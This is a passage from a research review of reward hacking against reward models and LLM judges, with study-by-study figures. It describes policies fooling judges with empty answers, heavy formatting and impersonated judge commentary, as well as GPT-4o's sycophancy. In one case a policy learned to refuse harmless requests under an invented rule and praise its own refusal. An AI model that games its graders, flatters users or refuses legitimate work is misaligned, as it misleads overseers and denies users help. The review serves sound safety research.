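The paper's headline false-positive rate, "as high as 80%", is close to Llama-3-70B's average. That model's highest rate was 95.1%, for a blank space submitted as the answer to competition mathematics problems.

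Comparing the judges with human graders on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem. On 500 such answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o.

Training a judge does not reliably protect it, as General-Verifier's 87% shows. Multi-sub RM did much better, even though it was trained on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself failed badly. Presumably few of the answers in that training data were empty, so Multi-sub RM had little chance to learn the larger model's mistake.

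To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, labelled each sentence as a wrong answer, and added them to the 160,000 examples. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set. The smaller one, Master-RM-7B, almost never accepted any of the ten empty answers, none of which appeared in its training data, and its agreement with people was 0.90. But these tests used fixed answers, and a policy in training might find something else that the new judge overrates. Zhao and colleagues found more triggers for GPT-4o just by searching for phrases similar to those they already had. GPT-4o accepted one of these on 16.1% of grade-school mathematics problems.

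They also found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduces false positives without any training. On grade-school mathematics, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero. On one of the general reasoning sets, where a judge often needs the question to grade properly, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Like the summariser, Zhao and colleagues' policy ended up producing text that no reader would accept. The judge was given the correct answer, which the reward model was not, but the policy's answers became so unlike normal ones that the judge still got most of them wrong. In this run, broad training did not provide the accuracy it is supposed to give a prompted judge as the policy changes.

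### Answers that look better than they are

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared by accident in a set of 16 training runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, the small model Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct.

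The share of HotpotQA answers that GPT-4o marked correct changed little for about 400 steps, then rose from about 30% to 95% within a few hundred more. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the policy had not trained on, the share rose from about 5% to 95%.

Su checked whether the answers had improved by looking for the reference answer, or its significant words, in each response to 150 SimpleQA questions.

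| SimpleQA, 150 questions | GPT-4o marked correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The policy had not become more knowledgeable. According to the post's summary, only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer, but the table shows that 6.7% is the share of all responses. Among the 47 responses that GPT-4o marked correct, about 15% contained it. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of this sample correct, and the post doesn't explain why that is so far below the roughly 95% that the training curve reached, even though the sample was taken at the end of training. On either figure, GPT-4o accepted many wrong answers.

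The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of invented background. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings and 55% had a section of invented background. In the other runs, these figures were at most 22% and 13%.

Noise in the judge doesn't explain the result. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five more times, the share marked correct stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of answers got the same grade every time. Averaging over more rollouts would not have removed such consistent mistakes.

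To test whether formatting alone could raise scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to several models' answers without changing their content, then graded them again. Answers from the policies that had not learned the exploit gained between 7 and 13 points. The exploiting policy's HotpotQA answers lost 4 points, perhaps because they already used a format that the judge scored highly. But its SimpleQA answers gained 10 points, nearly as much as the others, so the results support that explanation less clearly than the post suggests. GPT-4o might also have corrected some answers while reformatting them, and the post gives no count of reference answers after reformatting. Formatting clearly influenced the judge, but the invented background may also have raised scores.

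None of the other 15 runs showed anything similar. Four of them rewarded only mathematics, using an automatic check, so their policies never trained against GPT-4o. The policy therefore exploited the judge in one of the 12 runs that used a judge.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which was full of worked examples, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. Su reports no reward hacking in many runs since then, but doesn't give the number in the post. If the chance of an exploit was still one in 12 per run, 12 runs would all be clean about 35% of the time. It would take 35 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%.

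### Two cases at OpenAI with an unidentified scorer

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

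OpenAI does not say in either account how it turned the ratings into a reward. During reinforcement learning, a policy generates new answers that no user has rated, so something has to predict their ratings. A learned reward model would be the obvious choice.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

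OpenAI's measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward drew on. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better. Su's run had a similar weakness, because GPT-4o both supplied the reward and graded the evaluation. Su caught the exploit with a check that didn't depend on GPT-4o.

The second case is stranger and less harmful. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models increasingly used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. These metaphors became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of their use to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of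 the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would be expected to do so in about half.

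OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as training continued, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI suggests that developers can then reinforce such a habit by reusing a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

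In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it still picked up the habit of using these words, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in its coding agent, Codex. An exploited scorer can therefore affect later models even after developers remove it.

OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a learned reward model or a prompted grader. A reward model could have learned from its examples to score mentions of creatures highly, and a grader prompted to look for playful language could have overrated them too. The case shows that training on a reward can produce a habit nobody intended, but it isn't evidence for or against either kind of scorer.

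### A reward model built on a judge's verdicts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a failure that involves both a learned reward model and a prompted judge. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on labels from its general model DeepSeek-V3, which was prompted to compare pairs of answers. Lee and colleagues call this arrangement canonical RLAIF. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, averaged the results, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

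Despite these precautions, DeepSeek saw the helpfulness reward rise during training while performance fell on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases or errors in the reward model.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than in the summarisation study. Codeforces measures programming skill, but the reward was for helpfulness, so a policy trained on general requests might lose some programming skill even if the reward model judged helpfulness perfectly. To confirm an exploit, DeepSeek would have needed to show that people found the high-scoring answers less helpful, and the paper reports no such test.

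DeepSeek responded by using the reward model's preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training. For mathematics, programming and logic, it relied on automatic checks because it had found that neural reward models were prone to reward hacking in large training runs and expensive to retrain.

It isn't clear whether prompting DeepSeek-V3 to score the rollouts directly would have avoided the problem. Doing so would have removed the bias if it arose because the reward model copied DeepSeek-V3's verdicts imperfectly, but if the verdicts themselves were biased, the policy could still have exploited that bias.

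### Ordinary wrong answers

Most of the exploits so far are easy to recognise once someone reads the answers, but other policies have exploited judges without writing anything unusual. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that prompted judges for grade-school mathematics were easy to exploit with reinforcement learning, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also saw their judge's scores rise while the share of correct answers fell.

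Policies can also exploit trained judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies earned very high scores from the fine-tuned judges they were trained against, while a separate gold-standard judge rated them lower and lower.

Wrong answers that look normal are probably the hardest exploit to notice. A developer reading a sample of rollouts would quickly spot blank answers or repeated mentions of goblins, but would have to work through each mathematics problem to find the wrong solutions.

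### The cases side by side

The six main cases differ in almost every respect.

| Case | Scorer | Policy | What rose | What fell | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Learned reward model | Reddit summariser | Predicted human preference | Actual human preference | Labellers compared summaries in a planned test |
| DeepSeek | Learned reward model, with labels from a prompted judge | DeepSeek model in training | Helpfulness reward | Codeforces performance | Benchmark results during training |
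| Sycophancy | Several signals, including one based on user ratings; type not stated | GPT-4o | Flattery and agreement | No measured quality | Monitoring after release |
| Goblins | Not stated | GPT-5.1 and later models | Mentions of creatures | No measured quality | Complaints from users and staff, then word counts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Prompted 72B judge with reference answers | Model answering reasoning questions | KL divergence | Answer length, to under 30 tokens | The run collapsed |
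| Su | Prompted GPT-4o with reference answers | Qwen3-4B | Judged accuracy, from about 5% to 95% | Nothing much; true accuracy stayed low | A sudden jump in one curve |

Policies have evidently exploited both learned reward models and prompted judges. The cases can't show which kind fails more often, because researchers are more likely to write up a run that went wrong than one that went well. Only Su reports how many comparable runs had no problem. Developers have also been training against learned reward models for longer, so they have had more time to find those models' failures.

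The reward models also had a different task from the prompted judges. They had to judge summaries and general helpfulness, on which people often disagree. Both prompted judges only had to compare an answer with a reference answer, which should be about the easiest kind of grading. General models did this very well in the tests on disputed mathematical expressions described earlier, but those tests used a fixed sample of answers rather than answers from a policy trained against the judge.

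Reference answers also make an exploit easier to confirm, because Su could search each response for the right answer. If the same policy had been writing essays, it could have learned the same headings and bullet points, but no simple search would have shown whether the essays were better or only looked better. So the lack of well-documented exploits of prompted judges on essays or advice is weak evidence that the judges are safe for such tasks.

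The cases do weaken one argument for switching to a judge. Gunjal and colleagues criticise learned reward models for overfitting to superficial features such as length and formatting, and results from Stiennon and colleagues support this. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested in this way preferred it only 62.6% of the time. But GPT-4o, which had no training as a grader, also gave higher marks to long, heavily formatted answers, so replacing a reward model with a prompted judge doesn't remove this kind of bias.

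### Experiments that train against both

To find out which scorer is easier to exploit, researchers would need to train the same policy once against a learned reward model and once against a prompted judge, and track both runs with the same gold measure. No experiment found so far does this.

Two comparisons described earlier come close to testing this, with opposite results. In Whitehouse and colleagues' mathematics runs, a learned reward model made the policy worse and no prompted judge did. In Chen and colleagues' tests on open-ended requests, it was the prompted judge that made the policy worse, but all the scoring was done before training, so the policy had no chance to exploit the judge.

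Researchers can't tell from results at the end of training whether a scorer was exploited or was poor to begin with. For that, they need to record both reward and quality throughout the run.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tracks both the training reward and an independent check on it. The paper compares several verifiers, which check whether a mathematical answer is correct, by using each to train a policy on the same set of problems. At every checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 problems and had GPT-4o independently grade the policy's answers.

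A small verifier that the researchers had fine-tuned did well on fixed test answers, but the policy learned to exploit it. The training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades, accuracy fell, and the run eventually collapsed. Runs with an untrained verifier and with a rule-based checker stayed stable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, places the divergence near step 450 and reports that the policy did not exploit a discriminative verifier, which outputs a score without generating text.

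This is the closest thing to a fair test, and it favours the untrained model. It doesn't settle the question, because the paper doesn't describe any of these verifiers as a reward model trained on preferences. GPT-4o is also an uncertain gold measure, since Su's policy learned to fool it. Stability in one run doesn't mean that a verifier is robust, and the same paper later shows that simple patterns can fool both general and fine-tuned verifiers, as Zhao and colleagues found with empty answers.

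A better experiment would need several policies, because some find exploits more readily than others. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. In Su's runs, too, only one model found the exploit, and only with one mixture of rewards.

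Such a comparison would also need many runs. Suppose policies exploit one kind of scorer in one run out of 12, as in Su's experiments, and the other kind in one run out of four. An 80% chance of detecting even this threefold difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would require nearly 80 runs with each scorer. With one run of each, by far the most likely result is that neither policy finds an exploit.

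## Whether a more capable judge prevents exploitation

A supporter of prompted judges could accept all of these cases and still expect exploitation to decline as judges improve. Many of the exploited judges were small or are now old, and a developer can replace a judge with a better general model without retraining anything else. If policies exploit gaps in a judge's understanding, better models should close those gaps.

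A judge can be more capable because it is larger, because it reasons before scoring, or because it is further ahead of the policy it grades. Experiments published in 2026 varied all three. Policies still exploited the stronger judges, but usually later and after improving more.

### Larger judges that only give a score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, tests this on open-ended requests. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge, which reasoned at length before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges. Finally, they used the gold judge to score each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

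The main experiments use trained judges, which limits how far the results apply to prompted ones. The advantage is that every judge learns the same standard, so differences between the policies come from the judges' size and method.

The first set of judges had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and gave scores without any reasoning. Each supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, over up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge gave them lower scores. By the end of training, every policy was hacking its judge, regardless of the judge's size. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores generally peaked higher and declined later, much as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models.

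Yixin Liu and colleagues also added a KL penalty when training the Llama policy with the largest of these judges. The policy hacked the judge at all four penalty weights they tested, which were between 0.001 and 0.1.

### Reasoning judges that seemed to work

The researchers then trained judges that reason before scoring. Through distillation, these judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using a reward that fell with the square of the distance from the gold score. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, cutting the share of unusable judgements from 5–10% to under 1%.

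With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores rose throughout training, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the scores reached a higher peak than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but they still fell afterwards.

The sudden late improvement prompted the researchers to read the policies' outputs. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them, and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers they read, and gpt-oss-120b scored these answers highly.

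The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to manipulate the score, because preliminary runs had produced some. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this exploit, but the gold judge still missed it.

The exploit also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and GPT-4.1 was the judge in this test. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A much larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics, the policy scored 39.1%.

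The two Qwen policies did much worse on Arena-Hard, and the researchers suspect the base models explain the difference. They published full examples only from Llama policies, so it is less clear how much of the Qwen policies' rise in gold score came from better answers.

### What the reasoning judges depended on

Further experiments each changed one part of the recipe. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

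| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.88 | Hacking more severe than at medium effort |
| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
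| 4B, high reasoning effort | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, high reasoning effort | 89.34 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed most closely with the gold judge but still failed, which again suggests that a scorer's accuracy on fixed answers is a poor predictor of how reliable it will remain during training.

Longer reasoning helped. The low-effort judge gave the worst result and wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer. The medium-effort judge wrote about 200. The high-effort judge gave the best result and wrote about 982, roughly 23 times as many as the low-effort judge.

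The researchers tested whether a good rubric could replace reasoning by having the gold judge write one for each request and giving it to the 14B non-reasoning judge. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90. After fine-tuning, they raised it by less than two points, and policies exploited the judge much as before.

Distillation made a surprisingly large difference. Without it, the 4B judge's agreement fell by less than a point, but policies trained against it hacked it much as other policies hacked the non-reasoning judges. Yixin Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its mistakes. A policy that learns to exploit the copy would also exploit the original, raising the gold score without improving the answers.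 The exploit Liu and colleagues found in the Llama policy fits this explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from copied mistakes.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B judges to choose between two answers, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. Each answer's reward was the share of its group that it beat. As before, the policy hacked the non-reasoning judge severely, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with the gold judge by manipulating it. On Arena-Hard, the second policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. In the mathematics experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues found that a policy hacked a judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it graded one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

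Training a policy against a reasoning judge takes a lot of computing. With a single-answer judge, policy training used 32 A100 GPUs and the judge used another 32. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,700 GPU-hours. Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so 1,200 steps would take about 46,000 GPU-hours.

### A judge with no fine-tuning

An experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to the choice a developer with a prompted judge would face. The researchers gave the original Qwen3-4B the grading instructions and let it reason, but did not fine-tune it. The policies quickly earned higher scores from this judge, but their scores from the gold judge showed only limited improvement. The researchers infer that the fine-tuned judge succeeded because it had learned the gold judge's standard, not because of any ability Qwen3-4B already had.

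This result comes from one small judge, and the policies trained with it may have gained little because it graded poorly from the start. Still, letting a general model reason was not enough to reproduce the results of the fine-tuned judges.

The main experiments also provide incidental evidence about much stronger prompted judges. The gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, were both general models given grading instructions. The Llama policy fooled both without training against either. A policy trained directly on gpt-oss-120b's scores would have more opportunity to find that judge's weaknesses, but when Whitehouse and colleagues did this in mathematics, they got a better policy.

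### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. This suggests that developers should use a judge that stays more capable than the policy. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy hacked it sooner. But this reduced both the judge's absolute capability and its capability relative to the policy, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

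In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Haosen Wang tries to separate the two. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using prompted judges from several model families. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct. It could not reason first, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and policy, with two to four runs of each. The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one combination.

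Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. To measure the damage, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, and then tracked the false-positive rate $F$ from its starting value $F_0$. The fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

The value of $h$ is 0 at the start of training and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong solution. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions at first and 47% later in training, so $h$ was about 0.37. The table shows seven of the 12 combinations.

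| Judge | Policy | AUC at the start | Steps until $h$ reached 0.3 | Average $h$, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

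The judge's lead over the policy does not explain how long each judge lasted. The 3B judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 in 17 steps against the smaller policy, while the 7B judge took 45 steps against the larger one. Yet the 3B judge had the greater lead by a skill-based measure and by size, at 6.3 times the size of its policy compared with 4.9 times for the 7B judge. A second pair of judge-policy combinations gave the same result.

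Across all 12 combinations, more able judges tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation between AUC and the later fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation for the judge's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. These intervals are wide, and Wang says that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Still, a judge isn't necessarily safe just because it is bigger than the policy. Size is also a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had average fooled fractions from 0.37 to 0.85.

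Wang's experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a policy becomes more capable than its judge, the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang saw no sign that the size gap mattered in that case.

### Strong judges and ordinary mistakes

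Even with Wang's best judge, the policies improved little. None of the 12 combinations raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, averaged over runs. The larger policy could have learned more from the same amount of training, since it gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward.

The stronger judges prevented much of the damage. After 150 steps with the 7B Qwen judge, both policies were as accurate as at the start, although the judge accepted more of their answers. With a 1B OLMo-2 judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge accepted nearly every answer.

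The solutions that the judges wrongly accepted looked like ordinary student mistakes. Wang and an AI agent read 220 of them, 20 from each of 11 combinations. The first error was a wrong method in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity from the problem in 28. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were usually shorter than the ones they rejected, so greater length doesn't explain why they were accepted.

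A judge that checked the addition would have caught that error, so reasoning might help a great deal against such mistakes. However, a policy can learn to interfere with a judge's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge did reason, and the policy learned to include commentary that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions did this. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

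### What a stronger judge buys

The clearest benefit of a more capable judge is that the policy reaches a higher peak quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measures this with Elo ratings, which place the results of comparisons on a single scale. A 4B policy reached a peak gold rating of 1488 when trained with a 4B judge that gave only an answer, and 1719 with a 14B judge of the same kind. On the usual Elo scale, the second policy would win about 79% of comparisons with the first. The judge kept getting more useful as it grew, even after it was much larger than the policy.

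Making the policy larger had an even bigger effect than making the judge larger. An 8B policy reached 1736 with the 4B judge, slightly more than the smaller policy reached with the 14B judge. According to the paper's formula, which was fitted to 16 combinations of policy and judge, doubling the size of an answer-only judge adds 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy trained with it adds 176.

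Reasoning helped in Yixin Liu and colleagues' experiments but not in these. With the 4B policy, the 8B reasoning judge reached 1507, while the 8B judge that only gave an answer reached 1549. A 14B reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8B reasoning judge. The two studies differed in judge training and gold measures, so a developer can't count on reasoning to improve every judge.

A stronger judge can also reduce the share of undeserved reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with the more expensive gpt-oss-120b as judges that check answers against medical and scientific rubrics. With gpt-oss-120b, the training reward stayed close to the scores from a stronger reference panel, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the newly credited criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science, weighted by importance. These shares did not grow during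 training, though the policy was still earning some of its reward from the judge's errors.

Some of this benefit may be possible without a bigger judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that changing the training method let a weaker judge match the result of a stronger one.

A more capable judge doesn't help much when the error is in its instructions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Mahmoud and colleagues found hacking even under strong verification. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material. Its answers became more complete but less concise and less factually correct. The judge with rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts,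 while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4%. A better judge would apply the same rubrics more faithfully and still reward the extra material.

The evidence therefore supports using a stronger judge to train for longer and reach a better policy, but not leaving the run unattended, because even a stronger judge gives no signal when its scores stop being reliable. The strongest judges in these experiments were models from 2025. Newer ones may stay reliable for longer, but developers will also train stronger policies against them.

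### Blind spots that judges share

A developer who doubts one judge can ask another. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, since a wrong answer that fools one will probably not fool the other. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested how far mistakes carry over between judges.

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem and judged them itself, without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the policy with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, and repeated the process once. The instructions restricted the policy's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of answers that matched the known solutions stayed at about 20%.

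Zhou then showed the policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table gives their false-positive rates for one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

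Every judge, including a larger model from the same family and models from two other developers, accepted more wrong answers after training. Requiring three judges to agree helped, but all three still accepted 65% of the wrong answers, averaged across the three runs.

If the three judges had made mistakes independently, all three would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. The actual figures were higher, so the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. After training, though, the problem was mostly that each judge had become so easy to fool.

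Making all three judges part of the reward did not solve the problem. The policy learned to satisfy them together, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The 14B Qwen judge, which Zhou had kept out of the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. A developer who relied on that judge as an independent check would have thought the policy had improved greatly, although its accuracy hadn't changed.

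Exploits that fool one judge don't always fool another. Haosen Wang gave a 3B Llama judge some wrong solutions that had fooled Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges sometimes did. The comparison was small, and some of the supposedly wrong solutions turned out to be correct. But it raises the possibility that exploits that still fool a stronger judge are likely to fool other judges too.

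The room for exploitation also depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of its answers that are correct, $F$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts $a(1-m) + (1-a)F$ of all answers, so it overstates accuracy by

$$(1-a)F - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

A policy with 20% accuracy can therefore gain up to 80 points of false credit. When Zhou let the policy reason normally, it started at 84% accuracy, and after training the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. Zhou found no hacking on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the policy answered with 89% accuracy. The danger is greatest on tasks the policy often gets wrong, which are also the tasks developers most want it to improve on.

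Lack of capability doesn't fully explain why Zhou's judges missed errors, since the 4B judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers when instructed to recompute the answer before judging, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Seeing a plausible solution seems to have made the judge more likely to agree with it. Writing an answer first still depends on capability, because a judge that can't solve the problem has no reliable answer to compare. In a test on programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge's choices worse but helped every larger judge.

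### Using one model to check another

These results matter for measuring exploitation as well as for choosing a judge. A second language model can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges without rubrics exposed the problem because they applied a different standard. In Zhou's experiments, the extra judges had the same task as the original one and made many of the same mistakes.

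Using a second judge from another company does not by itself make the check independent. Gemma-3-12B accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than the policy's own Qwen judge did. Using a stronger judge is not enough either, since gpt-oss-120b was not an independent check despite being far larger than the judge that had trained the Llama policy.

Agreement between judges can make an exploit look like progress. In an experiment by Yixin Liu and colleagues, the training reward and the gold score both rose, and the policy did well on a public benchmark that used a different judge. A developer who saw only those results would probably have released the policy. The researchers found the problem by reading its answers.

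## Whether exploitation can be foreseen and noticed

A team that has dropped its reward model still has to decide whether its judge is safe to train against. Comparing the judge's judgments with people's on ordinary answers isn't enough to decide this, as the empty answers in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* showed. The team could also test the judge on known kinds of bad answer, but a policy may never find some of the weaknesses the test reveals. In the comparison of mathematical verifiers described earlier, the untrained verifier accepted nonsense answers at a high rate in tests, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit this.

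### Exposure

For a policy to learn an exploit, it has to write the bad answer at least occasionally, and the judge has to accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in one number, which they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \, \hat{p} \, F$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit a given pattern, and $F$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards per step for that kind of bad answer when training begins.

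Suppose the policy writes 256 answers a step. If 1.5% of them only claim to be correct, and the judge accepts 60% of these, the policy earns an average of $256 \times 0.015 \times 0.6$, or about 2.3, rewards a step from them. If 0.3% contain only an opening phrase, and the judge accepts 90% of those, the policy earns about 0.7 rewards a step from them. The opening phrase would look like the more serious weakness in a test of the judge alone, because the judge accepts it more often, but the policy earns rewards for the bare claim more than three times as often.

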